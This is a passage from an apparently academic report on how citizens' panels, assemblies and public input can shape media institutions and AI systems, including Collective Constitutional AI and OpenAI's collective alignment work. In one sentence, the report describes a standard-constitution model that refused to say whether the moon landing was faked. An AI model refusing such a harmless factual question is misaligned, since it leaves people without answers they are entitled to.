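| Citizens' Parliaments in four countries, 2025 | About 20 in each | Open call, then selection for diversity | Media, with a few demands about algorithms |
| US experiment on political video, published 2025 | 114 | Online research panel | Both |

The Finnish jury discussed forests, but researchers used it to test how a jury's findings affect people who never attended, which is nearly everybody.

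### Six hours on public service media

Moss and Edwards ran their online assembly in 2020 to contribute to Ofcom's review of the future of British public service broadcasting. A recruitment service at the London School of Economics found the 46 participants, who each received a £100 voucher. They met for four 90-minute sessions over two weeks. They learned about public service media in the first session, discussed its value and future in the second, drafted recommendations in the third and voted in the fourth. For the first three sessions they stayed in the same small groups, each with a facilitator, and could ask experts factual questions.

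In one group, a participant thought it wrong to make everybody pay for arts programmes that only some people want, since private companies already provide plenty. Another totally disagreed, because many people face high barriers to learning later in life and a good programme can show them where to start. A third suggested giving the arts, science and sport airtime in proportion to the number of people interested in each. Moss and Edwards note a problem with this seemingly fair proposal, since education is partly meant to change what people are interested in.

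In another group, a participant said that public broadcasters should offer things people might not choose for themselves but would benefit from, then asked, "who decides what is good for us?" The assembly never answered that question, but it showed that ordinary participants raise it without being prompted by philosophers. Moss and Edwards used Forst's tests to analyse how people dealt with it.

Participants also ranked the ideas that had come up. According to Edwards and Moss, in *Creating a sustainable future for the BBC*, the highest-ranked were:

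- universal access
- independence
- diverse content
- programmes that might not make money, such as science, arts and children's programmes
- diversity on screen and among the people who commission and make programmes
- trusted news

Participants in the assembly also thought it very important to review the purposes of public service media regularly. The assembly wasn't about recommenders, and nobody asked participants how much of one value they would give up for another, so the list doesn't show this.

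The group did not represent the UK well. Two participants came from Scotland, one from Northern Ireland and none from Wales, while 26 came from Greater London. Only one was 65 or over, and none had a routine or manual job. These gaps matter a good deal for some of the questions they discussed, such as whether broadcasters reflect the UK's cultural identity. Edwards and Moss also suspect that people who agreed to take part already had opinions about the subject.

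The organisers also influenced the agenda. They asked participants to discuss four purposes that Ofcom had written, and they compiled the recommendations for the final vote based on what the groups had said. Participants still raised objections. One wanted an "honest conversation" about whether the country still needed the BBC, and another thought Netflix better represented people of different backgrounds. Moss and Edwards studied transcripts instead of comparing opinions before and after, so their evidence shows how people argued but not how many changed their minds.

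Ofcom received the results, and the government later produced a white paper and a media bill, but it would be hard to trace any part of either to the assembly. One participant had said that people want a broadcaster to hear them, "but not just to be fobbed off". Edwards and Moss now recommend regular citizens' assemblies on the BBC across the UK's nations and regions. Ofcom would use the outcomes to judge the BBC's performance, which would at least let participants find out whether anyone had listened.

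Germany's 2024 forum on disinformation had a better claim to reflect the population, because its 120 members were chosen by lottery. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, ran it with the federal interior ministry, and the members gave the interior minister their recommendations that September. A lottery reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, since people can decline the invitation. A ministry that helps run a forum also helps decide which problem citizens will discuss.

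### Four parliaments of twenty

For the Citizens' Parliaments on Media and Democracy, research teams in Austria, the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Ireland each brought together about 20 people for four full days between March and May 2025 (Sedlaczek, Peissl and colleagues, 2026, *Future roadmap for European media and democracy*). Participants watched introductory videos, questioned experts, chose subtopics, and then drafted resolutions and voted on them.

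All four teams recruited through open calls. *Leaflets and online guidance on participatory media practices* (Monnot, Peissl and Sedlaczek, 2026) reports that the Irish team bought newspaper advertisements and put up posters in more than 30 places around Limerick. The Czech team interviewed a shortlist and picked people with different backgrounds and political views who seemed willing to talk constructively and attend every session. Fourteen of the Czech group's 20 members were women, and most had been to university. People who give up four Saturdays to discuss media regulation are probably unusual, even if organisers carefully balance ages and regions. Sedlaczek and colleagues accept that the groups weren't strictly representative.

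Each parliament chose its own voting rule. The Czech one required two thirds of the votes. The Austrian one adopted a resolution unless more than three people vetoed it. Slovenia used a public majority vote and Ireland a secret ballot. The rule could easily decide whether a resolution passed, as two imaginary votes among 20 people show.

| How people feel about a resolution | Austrian rule | Czech rule |
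|---|---|---|
| 5 support it, 3 veto or oppose it, 12 have no view | Adopted | Rejected |
| 16 support it, 4 veto or oppose it | Rejected | Adopted |

The Austrian rule lets a small group block a resolution it strongly dislikes, but it also lets a resolution pass with little support. The Austrian parliament adopted 50 resolutions and blocked none, and Sedlaczek and colleagues observed that people sometimes held back from a veto. The committees drafting the resolutions became slightly competitive about how many they could produce. Ireland's parliament adopted 22 resolutions and also rejected none, but most won over 80 per cent of the vote in a secret ballot, which is better evidence of agreement. The Czech parliament adopted 31 and the Slovenian one 30, and both rejected some proposals. Slovenian participants became more willing to disagree as the sessions went on.

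Sanders's worry about who dominates a discussion proved partly right. Men and older people tended to dominate some group discussions in Austria and Slovenia, and some migrants in the Slovenian parliament struggled with the language. Participants often dealt with these problems themselves. The Irish group introduced a speaking stick to encourage quieter members, and people in all four countries asked silent colleagues for their opinions. The Irish citizens also overruled their organisers because they thought the schedule too tight. They postponed a vote until the next session and formed a committee to improve the wording in the meantime.

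### Four demands about algorithms and AI

Only four of the 133 resolutions deal with algorithms or AI tools. Three of them are Austrian:

- Online media should add translation tools, so that people who speak other languages can follow the news.
- Digital platforms should have to disclose their algorithms and label content that bots have created.
- Social media companies and the EU should have algorithms changed so that fewer closed "bubbles" form and harden.

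The Irish parliament asked the EU to analyse personalised algorithms regularly in order to reduce personalisation and targeting. The Czech and Slovenian parliaments adopted nothing on either subject.

Most of these demands concern social media. The translation demand is the only one that a newsroom would carry out with its own software, and it doesn't cover how to rank stories. The Austrian demand about bubbles comes closest to setting an objective, but engineers could read it in at least two ways. They could show readers more stories in common, which would lower fragmentation, or they could keep each reader's topics the same and add more points of view on each. The resolution's wording about strengthening diversity and plurality of opinion favours the second reading but doesn't rule out the first.

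Citizens can make precise requests. The Austrian parliament asked the public broadcaster ORF for at least eight minutes a day of reporting on local events in its regional programmes, based on suggestions from the public. The Slovenian parliament wanted women to make up half of the experts in all programmes. Both requests are specific enough for an engineer to turn into rules. Participants would therefore probably have said more about recommenders if someone had asked them to.

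The citizens did not deliberate on AI, because the researchers had fixed three broad topics in advance: media systems and regulation, representation in the media, and participation in and through the media. Sedlaczek and colleagues acknowledge that this affected the results. In all four countries, participants gave a lot of attention to the media's role in representing society and enabling participation, and less to its role as a watchdog over the powerful. But the timetable devoted a whole day to representation and another to participation. The results therefore don't show that Europeans care little about investigative journalism or AI.

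Some resolutions would still affect a newsroom's AI system indirectly. The Irish parliament wanted journalists to revisit inaccurate or controversial reports. In the acquitted teacher's case, the newspaper might then correct the old story that its recommender keeps promoting. The Slovenian parliament adopted the principle "Nothing about any social group without that group" for media coverage. A newsroom could apply this principle when choosing who writes a chatbot's instructions about disability, for example, although the participants had programmes and articles in mind.

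Four days of discussion also produced demands that are easy to challenge. The Irish parliament wanted the EU to require a traceable identity from anyone who posts on a platform. This might deter people from spreading lies, but it might also deter a care assistant from describing how a home treats its residents.

### A hearing, but what else?

The organisers worked to get the resolutions noticed. Monnot and colleagues describe a round table in the Czech Senate, an event at Slovenia's culture ministry and a presentation at a press club in Vienna, all in June 2025. The Austrian team later discussed its results with the media spokespeople of two of the three governing parties. In January 2026, two delegates from each country took some of the demands to the European Parliament, where two members responded.

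Politicians in Slovenia and Ireland were working on media laws at the time, which made the citizens' resolutions more likely to have an effect. In Slovenia, the project's leader cited the resolutions when a parliamentary committee was discussing a new media act, which parliament passed in September 2025. In November, ten of the Irish citizens presented their resolutions on live television to a parliamentary committee that was redrafting media legislation. The committee promised to consider them.

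That is a better reception than many mini-publics get, but a promise to consider something is a weak commitment. Donders and colleagues' suggestion for Flanders would help, because if a committee had to explain which resolutions it rejected and why, citizens could check its reasons. Without such explanations, it is difficult to tell an influential mini-public from one that happened to ask for what ministers already wanted.

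Most of the evidence about the sessions comes from their organisers, who kept observers' notes, recorded the plenary discussions, surveyed participants after each session and interviewed five people in each country at the end. Participants were largely positive, and many felt they had learned from people unlike themselves. But they had volunteered, so a broadcaster can't infer from their enthusiasm how a reluctant listener would feel.

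### Voting on how a model describes a debate

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) asked people how a language model should describe political video. They recruited 114 Americans who already used generative AI and paid each $30. Participants looked at GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. A chatbot then interviewed each of them about what they wanted from such a description, asking follow-up questions, and they joined an online group discussion. They then had 48 hours to vote on four options: keep the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to send feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

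The experiment tested four voting systems. Each participant had tokens to divide among the options. In two groups, everybody had the same number. In the other two, a fifth of the participants had four fifths of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. Under weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens, so four tokens counted as two votes.

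The square root in quadratic voting greatly reduces the advantage of participants with more tokens. In a group of 30, six people would share 80 per cent of the tokens and the other 24 would share 20 per cent. If the tokens are split evenly within each set, one of the six has 16 times as many as one of the 24. If both put all their tokens on a single option, the richer participant has 16 times as many votes under weighted voting, but only four times as many under quadratic voting.

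Sharma and colleagues report how the average participant divided their tokens:

| Voting system | Keep the model | More facts | Feedback | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

Some rows don't add up to 100 per cent, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent. The averages also count each person equally, so they aren't the final tallies in the groups where people had unequal numbers of tokens.

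Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but in these figures more facts came first and emotions second in every group. The voting system had a clearer effect on what people thought of the process. Participants with equal tokens rated the process higher for political equality, and quadratic voting made people less worried about unexpected results. But overall satisfaction was highest, at 4.17 out of 5, in a group with unequal tokens.

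The study also compared the public with ten people who worked in or studied the media. Sharma and colleagues say that these experts emphasised emotion and narrative, while the public wanted factual clarity and emotional neutrality. That contrast looks too neat, because emotional analysis was the public's second choice, and people raised the speakers' feelings both in their private chats and in the groups. One person complained that the model had missed the situation so badly that "I could have just read the subtitle instead". The researchers recruited the experts through personal contacts, so the experts can't represent American journalism as a whole.

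Sharma and colleagues found that people wrote at greater length in the group discussions than to the chatbot. The private chats tended to begin positively and turn into suggestions for improving the design, whereas the groups began with concerns and debate. The study describes these differences in style but doesn't measure whether either kind of discussion changed anyone's vote. Every participant took part in both, and no comparison group voted without them. The researchers plan to compare their method with voting that involves no deliberation.

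The sample has some common gaps. About half the participants were Democrats and 22 per cent were Republicans, and nobody was over 54. Republicans seemed less keen on adding facts and keener on a feedback system, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who never use generative AI couldn't take part, although they may also see news summaries generated with it.

Some participants doubted that any developer would act on their votes, and nothing in the experiment suggested that one would. Anthropic, by contrast, has trained a model on principles that members of the public helped to choose. Still, the participants in this experiment chose between concrete ways of changing a model, which is much closer to the decisions engineers make than listing values is. A broadcaster could similarly show a panel several summaries of the same debate and ask which one to publish.

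A broadcaster could also use a comparison group to find out whether discussion mattered. This is difficult to arrange but possible. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* reports a field experiment that compared 435 randomly selected people, who met their members of the German parliament in citizens' assemblies, with a control group of more than 2,000. The experiment concerned problems such as declining political trust and belief in conspiracy theories, not media policy. But a broadcaster could copy the design by inviting a random half of a sample to deliberate, then asking everyone the same questions about its recommender.

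### Reading the jury or reading about it

In November 2022, 33 randomly selected residents of Lapland, in northern Finland, spent two weekends discussing how the region should use its forests as the climate changes. The subject was sensitive because forestry is a major industry there. In their statement, they described the current situation and the main problems, and made ten recommendations, including an annual limit on logging.

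In *Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments*, Leino, Jäske and Setälä (2025) used the jury for a field experiment. They randomly divided a panel of adults in Lapland into three groups. One read the jury's own statement, one read a news story about it from Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, and one read nothing. All three groups then answered questions about forests and forest policy.

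The Yle story's headline was about limiting the felling of young forests. The story covered three of the more controversial proposals and briefly explained how the jury worked, but left out the sections on the current situation and the main problems. An editor would probably consider this normal, since a logging limit is newsworthy and few readers want all ten recommendations.

People who read the statement knew more facts afterwards, but their attitudes didn't change and they felt no more able to influence decisions. The news story brought no general gain in knowledge and in some respects reinforced false beliefs, according to the University of Turku's *Citizens' Jury Statement Increased Readers' Knowledge of the Issue*. It also left readers less satisfied with how forests are managed and less likely to think the management fair, which Leino and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps readers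 of the story learned what the jury wanted to stop without learning why the problem was difficult.

One story about one jury can't show what news coverage does in general, and a fuller article might have worked as well as the statement. The experiment also gave people the statement, which hardly anyone would look for on their own. Leino and colleagues point to one system that avoids this problem, the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which every voter receives a jury's statement by post before a referendum. Several studies have found that voters learn from these statements, though some evidence suggests that people use them to confirm what they already think.

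Most mini-publics depend on journalists, who don't always find careful discussion interesting. Leino and colleagues cite a study of the G1000, a large citizens' summit in Belgium, which found that reporters covered the early stages heavily, including the quality of the sandwiches, but lost interest towards the end.

The results suggest a practical difficulty with Lafont's hope that mini-publics could start a wider debate by publishing their reasons. In Lapland, the jury's reasons helped readers understand the issue, but the news story left out much of the background that explained those reasons. A broadcaster that held a citizens' jury on its own recommender would have a further problem, because its journalists would be reporting on criticism of their employer. It could publish the jury's full statement alongside the news story and let the jury's members check the summary before it appeared.

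## How can a public's conclusions be built into an AI system?

A citizens' panel writes its conclusions in sentences, which people who weren't on the panel have to translate into the labels, weights and thresholds that a recommender uses. Their choices can change the effect of a conclusion even when its wording stays the same.

Suppose a panel advising a British public broadcaster agrees that its news app should "show people views from outside their region". Before the app can do this, the broadcaster needs a definition, a label, a weight, a test and a report.

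### From a sentence to a front page

The editors would probably define what counts as an outside view. A reader's region could be Cumbria or the whole of northern England. If any quoted opinion is a "view", then a quote from a minister in London counts as an outside view in almost every political story that a reader in Cumbria sees, and the app could comply with the panel's conclusion without changing. The editors could instead exclude national politicians and count only stories that quote someone from another region on an issue that also affects the reader's own. That seems faithful to the panel, but some members may have wanted to hear about problems their own region doesn't have.

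Software then has to label the stories. Out of 1,000 stories, the editors think 200 meet the definition. A language model finds 160 of these and wrongly labels 80 others, so a third of its 240 labels are wrong. On a stricter setting, it finds 120 of the 200 and wrongly labels 20 others, so one label in seven is wrong. A data scientist has to decide whether it is worse to miss a story that meets the definition or to label one that doesn't. The broadcaster could ask a sample of the public to label the stories, much as the Australian researchers planned to do for public value, but somebody would still have to write the question put to them.

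Next, engineers add a bonus to the score of every labelled story. For our reader in Cumbria, a report on the local hospital scores 0.70, and a labelled story in which Welsh farmers discuss flooding scores 0.55. A bonus of 0.1 leaves the hospital report first, while a bonus of 0.2 moves the farmers' story above it. The panel asked the app to "show" outside views but didn't say how prominent they should be. If the larger bonus cut clicks by 4 per cent in a trial, a product manager would probably decide whether the broadcaster could accept that.

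The test needs a pass mark, which the team running it might set. Requiring at least two labelled stories in the top ten for 90 per cent of users is better than requiring an average of two, which the app would reach if half the users got four and the other half got none. However, if a third of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, one in nine users with two labelled stories will see no genuine outside view (1/3 × 1/3). On the stricter setting, it would be one in 49. The team also has to decide whether to count labels or have people check the stories.

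Finally, someone at the broadcaster chooses what to publish. The statement "94 per cent of users saw views from outside their region" could accurately report the test result and still hide the mislabelled stories. An annual figure could also hide a bad fortnight before an election. To check such claims, an outsider would need the definition, the error rate, the size of the bonus and a record of any changes to them.

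All these people could act in good faith and still produce something the panel didn't want. The broadcaster could reduce this risk by inviting the panel back to compare finished front pages produced using different definitions and bonuses. Members could then correct a misreading without learning how the software works.

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, used public input to train a language model. The models they used are long out of date, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) records in unusual detail how the input was edited.

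The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to reflect the population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, but they didn't discuss the statements with one another.

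The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that this kind of training couldn't fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. That was a reasonable technical decision, although people who use a chatbot for news might consider that request one of the most important.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one about twice as large as the other. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with it. The cut-off was about 0.723. Two imaginary statements show how this works:

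| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.720 | Left out |
| 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.731 | Included |

The second statement is included even though slightly fewer people agree with it, because its support is more even across the groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is broadly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring protects the smaller group more than a simple majority vote would.

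The researchers, rather than the public, set the cut-off. Anthropic's standard constitution, the list of principles it used to train its Claude models at the time, contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly because their training method was more likely to work with a list of similar length.

They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this training method, called Constitutional AI, a model uses such principles to choose between possible answers, and further training makes the chosen kind of answer more likely.

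The editing removed much of the disagreement. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the developers dropped controversial statements, including some on whether the AI should prioritise individual or collective good. The public's help would have been more useful to an engineer on that question than on whether a chatbot should be respectful. The process also discarded information about how strongly people felt, and left the model to resolve conflicts between the remaining principles.

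Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
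| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Human raters rated the models about equally helpful and harmless. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model seemed less likely to give political opinions, so its survey answers were slightly less similar to those of both liberal and conservative Americans.

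These results show that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that the model obeyed the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle. Similarly, a broadcaster might change its ranking formula and never check whether readers in Cumbria saw the Welsh farmers.

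### OpenAI asks about particular answers

In 2025, OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec by showing people particular answers rather than asking them to propose principles. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the US. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

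Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best response. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and gave reasons. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

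The 80 per cent figure depends partly on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec can be read in different ways, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation. A different model might have produced a different figure from the same human answers.

OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would explain the disagreements. A model proposed some, and a researcher drafted others after reading participants' reasons. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

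According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported, to do more research and product development first.

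OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about political targeting, because someone who ranks four answers to one prompt can't easily see the effects of individually tailored propaganda on millions of people. But participants might have changed their minds if they had heard this argument and discussed it. OpenAI also didn't show them its final proposals, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

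OpenAI has since worked on making people's reasons easier to inspect. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers. Scores based on these criteria predicted how people would rank answers that the researchers had held back. Outsiders can use the dataset to examine why people preferred an answer, which a ranking alone doesn't show, but OpenAI still decides what to do about those reasons.

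### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues reviewed projects that invited outsiders to rate answers, draft rules or look for faults, and found that most amounted to consultation. Participants could help adjust a model but had little say over whether to build it, what data to use or where to deploy it. Developers of general-purpose models may not be able to give the public much more influence than this, a limit the paper calls a "participatory ceiling".

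Suresh and colleagues give two explanations. One is that a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. The other is that a general-purpose model has to work for everyone, so its developers ask the public for principles that apply everywhere. This would be true even if a government or a charity owned the models. As an example, they imagine asking a teacher whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She could say much more about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in her own classroom.

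The panel's sentence about regional views has the same problem. It makes sense for a news app, but a general-purpose model also writes code and answers questions about recipes, where an instruction to include views from another region would be useless. The developer could generalise it to "consider diverse perspectives", but that wouldn't help the reader in Cumbria much.

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose two layers on top of the general model, which they call the "foundation". The "subfloor" serves one field, such as journalism or medicine, and includes shared data, tests and rules. The "surface" is a particular application, such as one broadcaster's chatbot. News organisations could agree on a way to test for regional views, and each could then consult its own public on how many of those views to show.

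The ceiling is a useful warning, but it may be less rigid than its name suggests. The 2023 experiment produced a general-purpose model with less measured bias. Suresh and colleagues chose their examples by judgement, and their case studies of the extra layers are hypothetical. They also want people to keep trying to influence the foundation, since problems there affect everything above it.

### Journalists try to build a subfloor

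In *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) explored what a shared layer for journalism might look like. They interviewed 20 people, including reporters, editors, union organisers and executives, and showed them an invitation to join an imaginary Newsroom Tooling Alliance that would develop a language model for journalism.

Many interviewees liked the idea of cooperating, especially to help small newsrooms that couldn't afford technical staff. But people at larger organisations described competing with their rivals to use AI better. One interviewee asked whether the alliance could match what OpenAI would pay for the same data. Others wondered whether a large publisher should get more votes than a small one and what role freelancers would have. A participant at a unionised newsroom warned that joining could set workers against each other if it interfered with their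 contract negotiations.

In the design that came out of the interviews, members would contribute articles to a shared pool and vote on how the alliance could use them. The alliance's data scientists would adapt an open model, and members would help check the results. If the alliance voted to generate sports reports, for example, members would check whether the scores were right and whether the reports described male and female athletes in equally empowering ways. A steering committee would represent large publishers, small publishers and freelancers.

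The researchers had planned to build a demonstration model but decided they first needed to understand these obstacles. As a result, nobody has tested whether the alliance could stay together or whether its model would be any good. Journalists and their employers would also hold the alliance's votes. That could protect newsrooms from technology companies, but it would give the acquitted teacher no more say than before.

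Several of the same researchers helped organise a workshop at Brown University on 30 April 2026, where about 40 journalists, technologists, researchers and organisers discussed how newsrooms could use AI on their own terms. *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms*, from the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, describes interest in shared tools such as LibreChat, an open-source interface that a newsroom can connect to its archive and to a model of its choice. Participants thought such tools would be easier to build and adopt than an independent model.

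Collective agreements can already make rules on AI binding. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, told the workshop that 67 of the union's agreements contained provisions on AI. One provision allows AI to assist journalists but not to generate original work. An employer that breaks such an agreement has to answer to the union, but it may not have to answer to anyone for ignoring a voluntary principle. The distinction between assisting and generating could still be difficult to apply because, as participants in one group pointed out, research often blurs into writing.

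### What a newsroom can control

A broadcaster can act on its public's conclusions without waiting for an alliance. Suppose it runs a chatbot on a rented model, and its citizens' panel wants answers about national issues to include views from more than one region. The broadcaster can't retrain the model, but it can influence the chatbot's answers in other ways.

| Lever | What the panel could ask for | How outsiders could check |
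|---|---|---|
| Choice of vendor | Notice before the model changes, and freedom to publish test results | Read the contract terms |
| Instructions | Include views from at least two regions | Read current and past instructions |
| Retrieval sources | Search reporting from every region | Count the sources by region |
| Output tests | At least 80% of answers include views from two regions | Repeat the test |
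| Refusal to deploy | No answers on national issues until the chatbot passes | Ask it about a national issue |

Choosing a vendor is a weak way to carry out the panel's wish directly, because no vendor is likely to sell a model designed around British regions. The choice mainly helps to protect the other methods. If the vendor can replace the model without warning, last month's test results may no longer be reliable.

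Instructions can stay close to the panel's own words, and the Nordic encyclopedia's editors used instructions to build many of their rules into its chatbot. But managers can reword the instructions in an afternoon, and reading them doesn't show whether the model follows them.

Retrieval sources are the documents a system searches before it answers, and they limit what instructions can achieve. If the broadcaster's archive contains few interviews with people in Cumbria, a system told to include Cumbrian views may quote the same two people every time, or invent some. Enni and colleagues report that the encyclopedia's editors wanted the chatbot to weight articles by their quality and how recent they were. Outsiders could inspect a list of sources fairly easily, but they would need to look at the answers to see which ones the chatbot used.

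Output tests are probably the best way to apply a public mandate to an AI system, because they measure what citizens asked for. The panel could read sample answers, say which are acceptable and help set the pass mark. A university or regulator could then run the test. It should keep some questions secret, since the broadcaster might otherwise improve only the answers it knew someone would check.

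The test also has to be large enough that a substandard chatbot is unlikely to pass by chance. A chatbot that meets the panel's standard in only 75 per cent of all its answers still has about a 15 per cent chance of reaching the 80 per cent pass mark on a random sample of 100 questions. With 1,000 questions, the chance is well below one in a thousand. Automated marking would make the larger test affordable, but people would have to check some of the marks, because the marking software can apply "views from two regions" wrongly, just as the labelling software can.

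A test matters more if failing it has consequences. The Norwegian encyclopedia Store Norske Leksikon built a chatbot but decided not to launch it because, in its view, current models "hallucinate too much". When Enni and colleagues looked in spring 2026, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Sweden's Nationalencyklopedin both had AI assistants but no published guidelines on how these should present their content, although Nationalencyklopedin was understood to be working on an editorial policy for AI.

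An institution's contributors, rather than its managers, can decide to refuse AI. In March 2026 the volunteers who write the English-language Wikipedia voted 44 to 2 to ban the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. The vote gave the ban more support than a management order would have had, but 46 committed volunteers are not a representative sample of Wikipedia's readers.

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose a more representative method for decisions about data. A "consent assembly" of randomly selected people would hear from different sides and then accept, reject or set conditions on a use of people's data, such as training generative AI. They haven't tried it yet, and an assembly's consent might not satisfy someone who objects to the use of her own data. But a broadcaster could adapt the idea to its chatbot by asking a panel to agree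 in advance on what would count as failure. If the chatbot then failed, the broadcaster would have to switch it off for national issues or explain publicly why it hadn't.

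## Would public control threaten editorial independence?

A citizens' panel that can make a broadcaster switch off its chatbot has some power over what the broadcaster publishes. Few people would object to the panel switching off a chatbot that kept inventing quotes, but they might object if it could also stop an investigation into a popular politician or make the recommender bury a report that most of the country found upsetting.

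A free press has to be able to tell a majority what it doesn't want to hear. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1976 that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or any sector of the population. An editor who had to follow public opinion would find it hard to report that a popular war was going badly, or that a much-loved charity mistreated the people in its care. This argument for independence doesn't rely on editors' skill, because even a mediocre editor can publish unwelcome news if the people who dislike it can't sack her.

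Public control of editors can turn into government control. Ministers could gain control of recruiting the panel, writing its question, choosing its experts or enforcing its answer. At ZDF, politicians used their seats on an oversight council to block a new contract for the editor-in-chief. In evidence to a House of Commons committee, the British think tank Demos cites a 2025 count that classed 512 of 606 state and public media outlets worldwide as "captured" or "controlled". Many of those outlets were presumably never independent, so the count doesn't show how often independent broadcasters lose their independence.

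However, governments can put pressure on a broadcaster even when the public has no control over it. The British government chooses five members of the BBC's board, including the chair. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, made the BBC take on the cost of free television licences for people over 75, after a few days of secret talks. Demos wants citizens to have a formal role at the BBC partly as a defence against this kind of pressure.

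### From advice to consent

Public control can range from consultation to a veto. For example, a citizens' panel that wants a public broadcaster's news app to show more foreign news might only be able to advise the editors, or it might be able to block their decisions.

| The panel's power | What the public gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A hearing | The broadcaster ignores it |
| Duty to reply | Public reasons for any refusal | Editors give in to avoid a row |
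| Use by a regulator | A cost for ignoring the panel | Editors work to the regulator's targets |
| Consent before a change | A veto | The panel blocks urgent or unpopular work |

If the panel only advises, editors lose little except time. They can also adopt the recommendations they already liked and ignore the rest, much as Flemish politicians did with survey results.

A duty to reply makes this harder. An editor could still refuse, but would have to explain why, for example that a tenth of users stopped opening the app when the broadcaster doubled the foreign news in a trial. The panel could then ask to see the trial results. But an editor sometimes can't give her real reason without exposing a source, and a timid editor might accept a bad idea rather than defend a refusal in public. Both problems are smaller if the duty covers only general policies, not individual stories.

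A regulator can press the broadcaster to follow the panel's conclusions by judging it against them. But the regulator first has to turn "more foreign news" into a measurable target, such as three foreign stories in the top ten. Editors could meet that target with three thin agency reports while a strong local investigation falls out of the top ten. Whoever appoints the regulator also gains influence over the news. CPBF North, which campaigns for press and broadcasting freedom, makes this point about Ofcom in *The Alternative Green Paper* (Media Reform Coalition, 2026), a collection of ideas for reforming the BBC. It argues that the government should not appoint Ofcom's board, even indirectly, and that a different body should review whether the BBC fulfils its mission.

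If changes needed the panel's consent, it could stop a new director general from quietly raising the weight on clicks from 0.4 to 0.8. It could also delay a repair to a recommender that was promoting a false story because its next meeting was two months away. Companies and politicians would have good reason to lobby its members, since a hundred people are easier to win over than a country. A veto is still less dangerous to editors than a power to give orders, because the panel couldn't use it to make the newsroom cover anything.

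Most newsrooms offer their audiences far less than this. Rivas-de-Roca, Forja-Pena and colleagues (2026), in *Journalistic Values and GenAI*, examined 21 leading news outlets in seven countries in western Europe and North America. Seventeen had ethics codes, but only six referred directly to AI. The provisions they describe cover human oversight, checking and disclosure. *Le Monde*, for example, doesn't allow AI to produce original editorial content and says the newsroom should systematically tell readers how it uses generative AI. None of these provisions lets readers help write or review the policy.

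Rivas-de-Roca and colleagues also report that publicly funded publications involved their audiences more and gave them a deliberative role. However, the sample contained no public broadcasters, and letting readers join a discussion on a newspaper's site doesn't give them a say over its software. The earlier Oxford working paper on newsroom guidelines similarly found few plans to use audience feedback.

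### Three plans for the BBC

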